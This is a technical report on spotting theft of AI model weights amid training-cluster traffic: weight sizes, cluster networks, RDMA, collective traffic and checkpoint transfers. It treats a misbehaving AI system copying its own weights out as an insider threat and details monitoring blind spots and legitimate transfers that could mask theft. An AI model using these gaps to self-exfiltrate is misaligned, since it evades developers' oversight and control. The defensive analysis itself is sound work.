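# Detecting the theft of AI model weights amid normal training-cluster traffic

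## Model weights, cluster networks and the path a theft must take

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial-intelligence model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own hardware, without the developer's restrictions. Weight exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of those numbers out of the developer's network, and detecting it depends largely on monitoring traffic. The weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) fill hundreds of gigabytes to a few terabytes. A transfer of that size would stand out on an office network, but a cluster training such a model normally moves many times that volume every few seconds, so a defender who searched there only for large transfers would find mostly normal traffic.

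*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, argues that weights deserve more protection than most other parts of an AI system because they condense the computing power, data and engineering that went into training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the work and expense of training but still needs the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is a much smaller secret, and the structure of the weights may reveal it. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It also found that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly.

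RAND also treated the large size of frontier models as an advantage for defenders, since terabytes are harder to copy unnoticed. That advantage applies to links to the outside world, but much less inside a training cluster.

### How large the weights are

The size of a weights file is, to a close approximation, the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) times the bytes that each one takes up:

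$$S = N \times b$$

Two open-weight models released in 2026 show how much the number of bytes per parameter affects a model's size. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 TB, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. That is 2.0 bytes per parameter, consistent with the 16-bit format that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, lists for the earlier GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost four times as many, but takes up only 1.56 TB, or about 0.56 bytes per parameter, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Its weights use a 4-bit format, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. At four bits each, the parameters would take up 1.40 TB, and the remaining 0.16 TB is presumably scaling factors and parts of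 the model kept at higher precision.

One model can also exist at several sizes. SemiAnalysis lists an 8-bit version of GLM-5.1 alongside the 16-bit one, with the same number of parameters and so roughly half the bytes. A defender who sets an alarm at the size of the full training copy could therefore miss the theft of a smaller copy that the developer itself made for cheaper serving. (A thief may also compress the weights further, which changes the arithmetic again.)

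Developers of closed frontier models seldom publish such figures, so this section uses an example cluster. It has 16,384 accelerators, the processors (mostly GPUs) that do the arithmetic of training, each with one 400 Gb/s network port. The cluster trains a model of 1 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, so the weights take up 2 TB. The ports are on the slow side for 2026. The cluster in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) has an 800 Gb/s-class port for each of its NVIDIA B300 accelerators, which would halve the example's transfer times.

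### Who might take them

An outside intruder first has to gain access, for instance through a stolen password, an unpatched flaw in software or a compromised supplier. RAND lists 38 such attack vectors in nine categories. An insider, such as an employee or contractor, already has some access and may know when the large jobs run. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

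The newest kind of attacker is a misbehaving AI system that runs inside the cluster and tries to copy its own weights, or another model's, elsewhere. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) argued that developers should treat such systems as a new type of insider, which may act with more autonomy than existing insider programmes have ever had to handle.

All of these attackers have to move the same bytes over the same links, which makes traffic monitoring attractive. They differ in how well they can pass for legitimate users. An intruder on a hijacked account may connect from odd places or at odd hours. An insider or an AI system can start a transfer from an account authorized to read the weights, and the transfer may look much like a scheduled job.

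RAND grades defences from SL1 to SL5 by the attackers they can probably stop. SL1 covers amateurs. SL2 covers professionals who make opportunistic or moderate efforts, but not insiders. SL3 adds insiders, criminal syndicates and industrial spies. SL4 covers standard operations by the leading state-backed groups, which the top states can carry out more than 100 times a year, and SL5 covers the handful of operations to which those states give the highest priority. RAND's measures relevant to network theft include monitoring copies of the weights across the organisation's network at SL2, automated anomaly detection at SL3, and hardware-enforced limits on output rate at SL4. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were between finishing SL2 and being solidly at SL3, though this was her own impression and not a published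 measurement. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft of requirements for the top level, describes the attacker at that level as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft counts misaligned AI models as a distinct form of insider threat but has no measures specific to them, partly because defences against states cover much of the same ground.

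This report does not cover theft by carrying disks out of the building, because that leaves no trace in network traffic. It also excludes distillation, which is imitating a model by using its answers, because the imitator never handles the weights.

### The four networks of a training cluster

The fastest links run inside a single server or rack. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) puts their bandwidth at about ten times that of the data-centre network outside, and gives 900 GB/s per accelerator for NVLink, NVIDIA's version, on the B200 chip. File sizes and the speeds of these internal links are given in bytes, but network port speeds are given in bits, so a 400 Gb/s port carries 50 GB/s. The number of accelerators that share such links varies widely. In the B300 cluster of *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* it is eight, and any larger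 group has to use the network between servers. The rack in *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) joins 72 accelerators, with 130 TB/s of bandwidth in total. Traffic among those 72 stays inside the rack, so monitoring at a switch outside the rack cannot record it.

The back-end fabric is the high-speed network between servers that links all the cluster's accelerators. It carries collectives, communication steps in which a group of processors exchange and combine data. The example cluster's 16,384 ports can together send about 819 TB per second, enough to move a 2 TB copy of the weights in roughly 2.4 milliseconds. No real workload keeps every port full all the time, but the comparison shows roughly how small one copy is relative to the fabric's capacity.

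The storage network brings training data in and takes checkpoints out (a checkpoint is a saved copy of the training run's state, including the weights). Operators often keep it separate from the back-end fabric, usually for performance. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a cluster with two physically separate networks, so that storage traffic doesn't slow training traffic. One network handles all the collectives, and the other carries datasets, checkpoints and cluster management traffic, at about 200 Gb/s from any compute node to the storage node. The cluster of 504 accelerators in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) also has separate network cards for the two kinds of traffic. This separation also helps defenders, because a stream of any size towards a storage machine is abnormal on a fabric that should carry only collectives.

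The front-end network carries logins, job scheduling, incoming code and users' requests to running models. Its gateways lead to the rest of the company and to the internet. Vendors divide cluster networks slightly differently. Cisco lists front-end, storage, back-end and out-of-band management networks. The out-of-band network is a separate path that lets administrators reach a machine even when its operating system has crashed. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, which covers Rubin-generation machines, describes an "east-west" InfiniBand fabric for computing and a "north-south" Ethernet fabric with segments for storage, ordinary management and out-of-band management. If only a switch's configuration separates two of these segments, an attacker who can change that configuration can connect them. The management network reaches every server, but it is easy to overlook because it is slow and carries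 little traffic. Even so, a common 1 Gb/s management port could pass 2 TB in under four and a half hours.

### RDMA, and why the host records so little

One place to look for a theft is on the servers. In an ordinary network connection, a program hands its data to the operating system, which copies it, cuts it into packets and passes them to the network card. Firewalls, packet-capture tools and security agents mostly work at the operating-system stage.

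This route is too slow for training clusters, so they use RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which network cards move data between the memories of different machines without the operating system handling each transfer. A program first has the operating system register a region of memory with the card. It then places short requests in a queue that the card reads directly. The card fetches the data and sends it, and the receiving card writes it into memory. In one variant, the RDMA read, a machine fetches data from another machine's registered memory without involving that machine's processor.

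*The Life of a Token* (2026) describes a further step, GPUDirect RDMA, in which the network card reads the accelerator's memory directly instead of copying the data through the server's main memory. The weights can then move from an accelerator to another machine without passing through memory that security software on the host would normally inspect. The paper also names InfiniBand, a dedicated type of network, as one widely deployed way to provide RDMA, and RoCE as the equivalent over Ethernet.

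The host's software can log which process opened the card and registered memory, and it can read the card's running totals of bytes. It has no record of each transfer, though, and neither the cluster's operators nor a security team can tell from the configuration files which path a transfer took. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* warns that the wiring plan, which pairs each accelerator with its own port, doesn't show which port a given transfer actually used. Similarly, an operator who turns on the option that lets accelerators start transfers themselves has only requested this behaviour and has no proof that the setting took effect.

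So monitoring has to happen on the network cards and switches. NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* describes BlueField-4, a network card that runs telemetry, threat detection and encryption on its own processor instead of the host's. That helps against an intruder who controls the host's operating system. But in NVIDIA's Rubin design, BlueField-4 provides the Ethernet ports, while separate cards connect each server to the back-end fabric, so inspection on BlueField-4 would probably cover storage and front-end traffic but miss the collectives.

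### Gathering, staging and crossing

A theft over the network ends when the weights cross the weight boundary, which the defender can define in advance. This boundary surrounds all systems that may hold weights: the accelerators that train or run the model, the storage that keeps checkpoints, and anything else with permission to read the weights. The clearest concrete version is the "Weight Enclave" of Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, an isolated part of the network for training, inference (running the finished model), fine-tuning and research on the model's internals. Everything that doesn't need direct access to the weights stays outside it.

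A monitored boundary is only useful if every copy of the weights is inside it. Thiergart noted in 2025 that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common. If the boundary includes those laptops, nobody can monitor it properly, and if it excludes them, the copies are already outside. RAND calls centralising all copies on a limited number of monitored systems a prerequisite for many other controls.

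Given a boundary, the path of a theft has up to three hops.

A thief who takes the weights from the training accelerators must first gather them, because no single accelerator holds the whole model during training. The training software splits the weights into pieces, or shards. If the example cluster spread one copy evenly over all its accelerators, each would hold about 122 MB. Real clusters usually keep several copies at once. With 16 copies, each spread over 1,024 accelerators, a shard would be about 2 GB, and a thief would need the shards of only one copy. Collecting them puts 2 TB onto the back-end fabric or the links inside a rack, where volumes of that size are normal. A thief can skip this step by taking a complete copy from a checkpoint in storage or from a group of machines that serves the finished model to users.

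Staging means assembling the weights on a machine that has a route out. Whether a large transfer is suspicious at this stage depends on the machine receiving it. Storage servers receive checkpoints and inference servers receive new models, so 2 TB arriving at either is routine, at least at the expected times. The same amount arriving at a login server or a data-preparation machine would be very hard to explain. A thief with a good enough route could skip staging and pass the shards on as they arrive.

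Crossing the weight boundary is the only hop that every network theft has to make, and the only one where weight-sized transfers are rare. Legitimate outbound traffic is mostly small: answers to users, logs, measurements and research results. The main exceptions are off-site backups and deliveries of weights to another site, which are scheduled and approved. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues would take even these off the network. In their draft, each Weight Enclave sits in a single facility, no network link joins one enclave directly to another, and any transfer above the outbound bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Under that rule, a weight-sized flow across the boundary would never be legitimate, so a monitor there would have very little to sort through. They acknowledge a serious drawback, which is that training spread over several distant sites might become infeasible.

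A defender therefore gets the most from monitoring the point where data leaves the cluster. But without a limit on outbound bandwidth, there is very little time to respond to an alert. A port that carries 400 billion bits per second can send two terabytes (16 trillion bits) in 40 seconds.

| Speed of the slowest link on the path | Time to move 2 TB |
|---|---|
| 800 Gb/s (a newer accelerator port) | 20 seconds |
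| 400 Gb/s (a port in the example cluster) | 40 seconds |
| 200 Gb/s | 80 seconds |
| 100 Gb/s | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| 10 Gb/s | 27 minutes |
| 1 Gb/s | 4 hours 27 minutes |

These times are best cases for the thief, because protocol overhead, disk speed and the receiver's capacity all slow a real transfer. The accelerator ports also belong to the back-end fabric, which should have no direct route to the outside, so 40 seconds is the time to gather the weights onto one machine through one port. Crossing the boundary would be as quick only if the gateway there were as fast as that port. Even so, a security analyst who takes five minutes to open an alert would be too late on any path of 100 Gb/s or more. On such a path, either the response has to be automatic or the warning has to come while the thief is still gathering or staging the weights. To detect the theft at those stages, the defender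 must distinguish it from the other weight-sized transfers that cross the network all day.

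## Collective traffic: how training moves the weights' volume many times a minute

Training repeats a cycle, called a step, many thousands of times. In each step, the accelerators process a batch of text, compute gradients (numbers that indicate how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error) and update the weights. Each accelerator works on only part of the batch, and in a large run it also holds only part of the model, so the accelerators must combine their results before the next step begins. Combining these results produces most of the traffic on the back-end fabric.

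### Which exchanges belong to which kind of training

Four operations account for most collective traffic. In an all-reduce, every member of a group starts with a buffer of numbers and ends with the sum of everyone's buffers. A reduce-scatter computes the same sum but leaves each member with only one slice of it. In an all-gather, each member contributes one slice and ends with the complete buffer. In an all-to-all, each member sends a different piece of its data to every other member.

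Which of these a training run uses depends on how the developer divides the work. Large runs usually combine several of the divisions below.

| Form of training | What one accelerator holds | Exchange | Data moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The same weights as its peers | All-reduce, usually at the end of a step | Gradients |
| Sharded data parallelism (FSDP, ZeRO-3) | A slice of those weights | All-gather and reduce-scatter | Weights and gradients |
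| Tensor parallelism | Part of every layer | All-reduce, several times per layer | Intermediate results |
| Pipeline parallelism | A run of consecutive layers | Direct sends between neighbours | Intermediate results |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the model's experts | All-to-all, before and after each expert layer | Intermediate results |

The experts in the last row are sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only one or a few of them.

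Tensor parallelism moves by far the most data in many runs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, measured three models of 39 to 145 billion parameters and found that it made up more than 99% of the communication volume. In a worked example the size of GPT-2, *The Life of a Token* has an all-reduce of about 50 MB every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism on the fast links inside a server or rack, so most of the bytes never reach a switch on the back-end fabric. Gradients, pipeline sends and expert traffic do reach it, and the gradients alone are large enough to hide a copy of the weights.

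### The bytes in a ring all-reduce

Suppose that N accelerators each hold a gradient buffer of M bytes and all of them need the sum. If each one sent its whole buffer to all the others, it would send (N − 1) × M bytes. The ring method costs far less. The accelerators form a logical ring and cut their buffers into N equal chunks. In each round of the first phase, which is a reduce-scatter, every member passes one chunk to its neighbour, and the neighbour adds its own numbers before passing the result on. After N − 1 rounds, each member holds one chunk of the finished sum. The second phase is an all-gather, in which the finished chunks travel round the ring for another N − 1 rounds until everyone has all of them. Each member has then sent 2(N − 1) chunks of M/N bytes:

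$$B = 2(N-1) \times \frac{M}{N} = \frac{2(N-1)}{N}\,M$$

With four members this is 1.5 times the buffer, and with hundreds it is almost exactly twice. Libraries also offer a tree-shaped version, which needs fewer rounds and suits small buffers. It moves the same total amount of data but spreads the traffic unevenly among the members.

A reduce-scatter or an all-gather is half of the ring procedure, so each device sends (N − 1)/N times the buffer. *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, quotes the same factors from NVIDIA's benchmark code. Amazon Web Services derives the all-gather factor for its own training chips by counting chunks in the same way.

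### The example cluster's hourly traffic

Let 64 of the example cluster's accelerators hold one copy of the model, at 31.25 GB each, and let 256 such copies train together on different data. Each accelerator then has 255 counterparts that hold the same part of the model in the other copies. At the end of a step these 256 accelerators all-reduce their gradients, which at 2 bytes per parameter fill another 31.25 GB. Each accelerator sends

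$$\frac{2 \times 255}{256} \times 31.25\ \text{GB} \approx 62.3\ \text{GB}$$

and the whole cluster sends about 1,020 TB, which is 510 times the weights. If a step takes 10 seconds, the cluster moves about 367,000 TB in an hour. A thief who copied the weights once across the fabric during that hour would add 2 TB, or about five millionths of the total.

The ratio of 510 is 2(d − 1), where d is the number of copies of the model that train together, as long as gradients and weights take the same number of bytes. It doesn't depend on the size of the model. If the same 16,384 accelerators held only 16 copies, a step's gradient traffic would be 30 times the size of the weights, and the theft would account for about 90 millionths of an hour's traffic.

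The calculation also assumes that each step has one gradient exchange, that the job runs for the full hour, and that every member of an all-reduce group is in a different server, so that all the traffic crosses the fabric. Gradients at 4 bytes per parameter would double the traffic, while a one-minute step would raise the theft's share sixfold. The calculation leaves out pipeline and expert traffic, which would lower the share. The 10-second step is illustrative, but it fits the hardware, because a 400 Gb/s port can send 62.3 GB in about 1.25 seconds. The estimate would have to be off by a factor of about 1,800 for one copy to reach 1% of the total.

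The share is much larger at a single port. An accelerator in the example receives about 22.4 TB of gradient traffic in an hour, so a thief who gathered all 2 TB on one accelerator in that time would add about 9% to its port's intake. Measurements of individual ports and pairs of machines may therefore be useful for detecting the theft, even though cluster-wide totals are close to useless.

### When the weights themselves circulate

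The normal traffic described so far consists of gradients, which match the weights in volume but not in content. Sharded training also sends the weights themselves. Under FSDP (fully sharded data parallel) or ZeRO-3, each accelerator permanently stores only a slice of the weights it computes with. It fetches the rest through an all-gather shortly before using them, then discards them. A typical training step has one all-gather for the forward pass, another for the backward pass, and a reduce-scatter for the gradients.

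If the example's groups of 256 worked this way, each accelerator would store about 122 MB of weights and send 3 × 255/256 × 31.25 GB, or 93.4 GB, per step. The cluster's total would rise to 1,530 TB, and two thirds of that would be weights. The fabric would carry enough weight data in every step to make up 510 copies of the model, so a detector that recognised weights by their content would raise alarms constantly.

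Sharding also affects the gathering hop of a theft. In the example, each accelerator receives only its own 64th of the model. But if a developer trains a smaller model with full sharding alone, without tensor or pipeline parallelism, every accelerator receives the entire model, layer by layer, in every step. Gathering the weights might then add no traffic to the fabric, so the defender would have to rely on the later hops.

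### What repeats from step to step

A defender can still use the regularity of the traffic if its volume and content are poor guides. Servers in a training job exchange the same amounts of data with the same partners at the same points in each step, which is very unusual for a data centre. *Alibaba HPN*, a 2024 paper on Alibaba's training network, contrasts the millions of small flows in general cloud computing with the few periodic bursts, at up to 400 Gb/s, that each server produces in training.

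In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for fixed partners. They worked on a production platform whose operators couldn't see their customers' job settings. Using one minute of flow records from an internal cluster of 2,880 accelerators, they grouped any two accelerators that had exchanged data, then merged groups that occupied the same set of servers. This produced 19 jobs, which the cluster's users confirmed by hand. On five other jobs of 1,024 accelerators each, the method correctly classified every communicating pair as data-parallel or pipeline traffic. The grouping works only because accelerators in different jobs don't normally exchange data. One unexpected transfer between two jobs would merge them into a single group, which a defender could notice by comparing the groups with the scheduler's list of jobs.

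Message sizes also repeat. Jiang and colleagues found that the flows between a given pipeline pair stay the same size, while data-parallel exchanges split into flows of several sizes. *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports typical message sizes at Meta's network cards of 512 KB for all-reduce, all-gather and reduce-scatter, and 128 KB for all-to-all. Li and colleagues calculated the number and size of messages between each pair of accelerators from the model's design and parallelism settings, without running the job. For models without experts, their predictions of computation and communication time were about 95% accurate.

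That is accurate enough for tuning a training run, but detecting a theft from total volume would require a far better forecast, because an error of only 0.2% in one step of the example cluster would hide a complete copy of the weights. The useful part of the prediction is the list of pairs that should exchange nothing, because even a modest transfer between them is out of place.

Published studies differ on which traffic dominates. Li and colleagues attributed 85% to 99% of communication time to tensor parallelism. In *SAKURAONE*, Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026) profiled a 175-billion-parameter model on a Japanese cluster of 800 accelerators and found that pipeline sends took about 90% of the time spent in the communication library. They had divided the model into 16 pipeline stages, with frequent sends between servers, and profiled one accelerator in the first stage. Both results are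 plausible for their settings, but a defender should work out the expected mix from the configuration of the job being monitored rather than borrow either study's proportions.

Training traffic rises and falls on several timescales. Gangidi and colleagues described bursts that start and stop within milliseconds and can fill a port. Li and colleagues recorded the same pattern on one accelerator during the training of a 145-billion-parameter model, with near-identical blocks of traffic for each small portion of the batch. On a longer timescale, each training step ends with a data-parallel exchange. Jiang and colleagues used these step endings to reconstruct each accelerator's timeline from network records alone, and the result was within 0.3% of the timeline logged by software on the machines.

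*Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) reports that the share of traffic in a steady state is over 99% for simulated models without experts, about 97.5% for mixture-of-experts models and 98.82% in real traces. If the share in the real traces held by volume in the example cluster, the irregular traffic each hour would still be about 2,000 times the size of one stolen copy, so an alarm triggered by every irregularity would be useless.

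A more specific test is to check whether each machine receives about as much as it sends. In a ring all-reduce, every member sends the same amount and receives as much as it sends. Traffic also balances in a tree all-reduce, where every link carries the buffer once in each direction, and in a pipeline, where the gradients that come back are the same size as the intermediate results that went forward. In a theft, the machine that gathers the weights in the example would receive 2 TB, about 32 steps' worth of its normal gradient traffic, without sending a similar amount back over the fabric. This test is based on arithmetic rather than a trial, and it requires recording the two directions separately. The port readings that Konishi and colleagues published add both directions together, which would hide the difference.

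These researchers all wanted to make training faster or find faults, and none of them staged a theft in the traffic. Their figures therefore measure how regular normal work is. Estimating how often a defender would catch a thief would require a different experiment.

### Irregular traffic from normal work

Mixture-of-experts models are the most obvious difficulty, because how much data each accelerator receives depends on the tokens. An accelerator with a popular expert can suddenly receive data from many others, which looks somewhat like a machine gathering weight shards. The number of connections also grows. In Meta's jobs on 128 accelerators, all-to-all used an average of 15 RDMA connections per accelerator, compared with 4 for the other collectives.

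Even so, Li and colleagues call this traffic "semi-predictable". When they trained a small model of 1.3 billion parameters, the variation between pairs shrank over the first 500 steps as the model learned to spread tokens more evenly. Each expert layer also has four all-to-alls per batch, two in each half of the step. The second returns the tokens' results to where they came from, so its traffic matrix is the first one's with senders and receivers swapped. The backward half repeats the forward pattern. The popular expert's accelerator therefore sends back to each partner roughly as much data as that partner sent, within the same layer. (If the software uses a lower precision in one direction, the two amounts should differ by a fixed ratio.) A thief's collecting machine has no reason to send back similar amounts, so expert traffic resembles a theft for milliseconds but not over a full step.

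Stragglers, which are accelerators or links slower than their peers, disturb the rhythm instead. A collective can't finish until its slowest member does, so one weak link can stretch the step for the whole job. In one case that Jiang and colleagues describe, average data-parallel bandwidth fell to 30–60 Gb/s on some switches, against a usual 100–180 Gb/s. Slowness can break symmetry as well. Konishi and colleagues recorded one job in which six of a server's eight ports peaked at about 18.9 GB/s while the other two stayed near 8.0 GB/s. (In another job, all eight ran at about 22.6 GB/s.)

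A slow port is unlikely to be mistaken for a theft, because a theft adds bytes and a slow port only takes longer to carry the usual ones. Operators are more likely to mistake a theft for a harmless slowdown, since a fast theft that competed with training for a port could slow the job. Tools such as *ARGUS* (2026), which traces clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators and flags stragglers automatically, could help them find where to look, but a slow step on its own is weak evidence of theft.

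When a link fails, its traffic moves to other routes. Gangidi and colleagues found that this traffic spread unevenly across other switches and collided with the flows already there. They also found that several links failed at once more often than they had expected. *UB-Mesh* (2025) cites an estimate that if each link fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators has a failure more often than every 30 minutes. At the same rate per accelerator, the example cluster would have one about every three hours. A monitor that learned each link's normal load would therefore find unexplained surges several times a day. A monitor that compares pairs of endpoints should be largely unaffected, because the senders and receivers stay the same. Resending lost packets adds some data, but that data also travels between the same endpoints.

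Small research jobs are harder to deal with. On the cluster of Konishi and colleagues, 76.9% of jobs ran on a single server, while jobs on 17 or more servers made up only 3.3% of jobs but used 73.3% of the accelerator time. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) describes a cluster on which most jobs requested one accelerator, and only seven jobs in its sample spanned several servers. A job that stays inside one server sends no collective traffic over the fabric, so any large flow from it is worth investigating.

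Jobs on two to a few dozen servers are harder to monitor. Many last only tens of minutes, which leaves little time to learn their normal traffic, and their message sizes vary a lot from model to model. The mix of jobs also changes during a project. Konishi and colleagues saw work shift from large training runs towards medium-sized jobs from mid-February 2025, probably because the project had moved to fine-tuning. A researcher who copies a model between two servers for an experiment produces a one-way flow the size of the weights between machines with no history of contact. From traffic alone, that can look exactly like someone gathering or staging weights for theft.

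Job restarts can resemble theft just as closely. The scheduler may replace a broken server with one that has never communicated with the rest of the job, and *HyGra* (2026) notes that bandwidth typically fluctuates early in training before settling. Restarts and cancellations are routine. Konishi and colleagues counted 21 faults in three months, and 16.9% of all jobs failed, mostly early on. Jobs that users cancelled accounted for 73.5% of accelerator time, largely because people set generous limits and stopped runs once they had what they needed.

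A replacement machine needs the weights that its predecessor held. If the example cluster replaced all 64 accelerators of one copy, machines new to the job would receive 2 TB of weights in a one-way transfer, the same amount as in a theft. Whether the weights came from another copy over the back-end fabric or from a saved checkpoint, the traffic would break every regularity described above, and a defender could explain it only from the scheduler's record of the restart.

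## Checkpoints and weight deliveries: legitimate copies of the whole model

When a training job restarts, its replacement machines usually load the weights from a checkpoint. Unlike gradient traffic, a checkpoint contains a complete model that anyone with suitable hardware could run. Developers copy checkpoints and finished weights to new machines many times a day, so a defender has to distinguish a theft from legitimate transfers of the same content.

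### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint holds everything that a job needs to continue from where it stopped. Most of it consists of the weights and the data of the optimiser, the part of the training software that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares (the first and second moments). Developers who train with 16-bit weights normally keep a 32-bit master copy as well, because many updates are too small to change a 16-bit number. If the master copy and the two averages take 4 bytes each, the checkpoint of a model with N parameters takes up

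$$C = N \times (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 14N\ \text{bytes}$$

The example model's checkpoint is therefore 14 TB, seven times the size of its weights. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives 980 GB for a model of 70 billion parameters, or 14 bytes per parameter. A checkpoint also has smaller items. For the system that Wan, Han and colleagues built at ByteDance, *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) lists the step number, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the job's position in its training data.

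Real sizes differ somewhat from the formula. *From Detection to Recovery* describes a 504-accelerator cluster that trained a 102-billion-parameter model and wrote about 1,295 GB per checkpoint, or 12.7 bytes per parameter. That would fit a checkpoint without the 16-bit weights, which the training software can recreate by rounding the master copy. A defender would do better to learn the expected size from a job's first few saves. The cluster's operators could measure checkpoint size precisely because the volume written by programs on the servers matched the volume received by the storage system, at 20.55 GB per server.

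A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need the optimiser's data, so in the example, a transfer one seventh the size of a normal checkpoint would still contain the whole model.

### How saving shapes the storage traffic

Each accelerator or server writes its own shard of a checkpoint, because collecting the whole checkpoint on one machine first would be far too slow. The example cluster has 2,048 servers with eight accelerators each, and each server would write about 6.8 GB. A legitimate save therefore has many senders with small shares, which looks very different from a single machine writing 2 TB to storage. *From Detection to Recovery* describes a cluster where 60 servers trained together. At least 50 of them wrote at the same time in 87.9% of the recorded bursts. The ten busiest servers typically contributed 21% of the data.

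Asynchronous checkpointing pauses training only while the servers copy their shards from the accelerators into main memory. The servers then upload the shards in the background after training resumes. Wan and colleagues reported that a 405-billion-parameter job on 8,960 accelerators paused for 0.59 seconds per save, although the full save took 51 seconds. A dip in accelerator activity can therefore show when a save starts, but not when it ends.

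Someone could also steal the weights from the copy in main memory. In the *DataStates-LLM* (2026) experiments, each accelerator's shard was 10–15 GB, and each server reserved 80 GB of main memory, enough for about one full version of its four accelerators' shards. Security software on the host can inspect this memory, but an intruder who controls the host can read it too.

In-memory checkpointing keeps recent copies out of the storage system. Each server sends its shard to the main memory of one or more other servers, and a replacement machine can fetch the shard from there after a fault. One such backup would send 14 TB over the network between the example cluster's servers without leaving any record in storage. A monitor can identify the backup partners from past traffic if they stay the same from one save to the next, but it needs the scheduler's list if the scheduler reassigns them after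 every fault.

Between saves, the storage network can be very quiet. During pretraining, the cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* saved a checkpoint about every 2.2 hours. Each save took roughly 18 seconds, so saving took up 0.22% of the time. In two later phases with longer texts, the interval rose to 3.3 hours and then fell to 1.4 hours, and saves took about 30 seconds. Once a job had started, traffic between saves fell to almost nothing, because the servers kept the training data in their own memory. On a network like that, the job itself can't explain a large read between saves. But this cluster spent about 97% of its time on single jobs that used nearly every server, and a platform that many teams share is much busier.

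The same cluster's write bursts averaged 40 GB/s, only 16% of the storage system's maximum of 250 GB/s. At that rate, writing the example's 14 TB would take almost six minutes. Larger developers have had much faster storage for years. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its language models, describes 7,500 storage servers with a sustained throughput of 2 TB/s and a peak of 7 TB/s, but checkpoint bursts still briefly filled the storage network. ByteDance's system could read or write 10 TB/s. Some research clusters fell in between. IBM started with two storage appliances that could each write up to 155 GB/s and read 310 GB/s, according to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024). The experiments in *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) ran on a machine with 650 GB/s in total.

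All of these systems could in principle deliver the example's 2 TB of weights in little more than three seconds, so the receiving machine's network port would probably slow a thief more than storage would.

Old checkpoints also accumulate. *From Detection to Recovery* reports that storage grew by about 510 TB in 55 days, mainly from checkpoints. At 1.3 TB each, that would be nearly 400 complete copies of the model at different stages of training. ByteDance kept every checkpoint so that its engineers could trace problems later, and it moved the older ones to slower disks. Wan and colleagues noticed that evaluation jobs usually download a new checkpoint soon after it is created, and that people seldom open it again unless training has gone wrong. A defender can therefore watch for full reads of month-old checkpoints, which are rare.

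### Restarts, conversions and evaluations

Three kinds of legitimate job read a complete model from storage and load it onto other machines inside the cluster.

After a fault, a restarted job reads its last checkpoint. *From Detection to Recovery* reports that the loading phase of 20 restarts lasted 33 minutes on average, and that the servers read at an average of 151 GB/s. They also loaded training data in this phase, so they read far more than the checkpoint. Automatic retries came about 11 minutes apart, and 12 chains of retries included 73 attempts, so one persistent fault can cause several large reads within an hour or two. To reduce the load on storage, many operators have a single worker read each part of the checkpoint and broadcast it to the others that need it. The weights then cross the storage network once and the back-end fabric several times. The scheduler should have a record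 of the fault, the restart and the servers that took part.

Jobs that convert checkpoints for a different number of accelerators look more like the staging of a theft. A checkpoint from 8,960 accelerators may not load directly onto 64, because the shards are the wrong size. ByteDance used to solve this with separate jobs that downloaded the checkpoint, cut it into new shards and uploaded the result. These jobs took about 10 minutes on average before an evaluation and 31 minutes before training resumed. An intruder preparing the weights for removal would also use a machine outside the original job to fetch the whole model and write it out in a different form.

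Wan and colleagues replaced these scripts with software that picks out the right parts of the original checkpoint as a job loads it. Their aim was to save time, but the change also helps a defender by removing two transfers of the whole model per conversion and the extra copy each conversion left in storage.

Evaluation is the most frequent reason to load a checkpoint in a new layout. Over six months, Wan and colleagues counted 19,844 such loads for evaluation jobs, 13,080 for moves between training stages (from pretraining to fine-tuning, for instance) and 1,870 for resumed pretraining. That is about 190 a day, which an analyst could hardly check by hand. The count covers text, image and video models, many of which were probably much smaller than a frontier language model. It excludes loads that kept the original layout.

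Checkpoints sent for evaluation can go to different machines each time. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a system at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. For each checkpoint it tests, the system reserves an evaluation deployment, automatically moves accelerators to it and copies the weights there from the training cluster, which may be in another region. A fixed list of approved machines would soon be out of date, so it is better to check each copy against its reservation, which links a particular checkpoint to a particular group of machines for a limited time.

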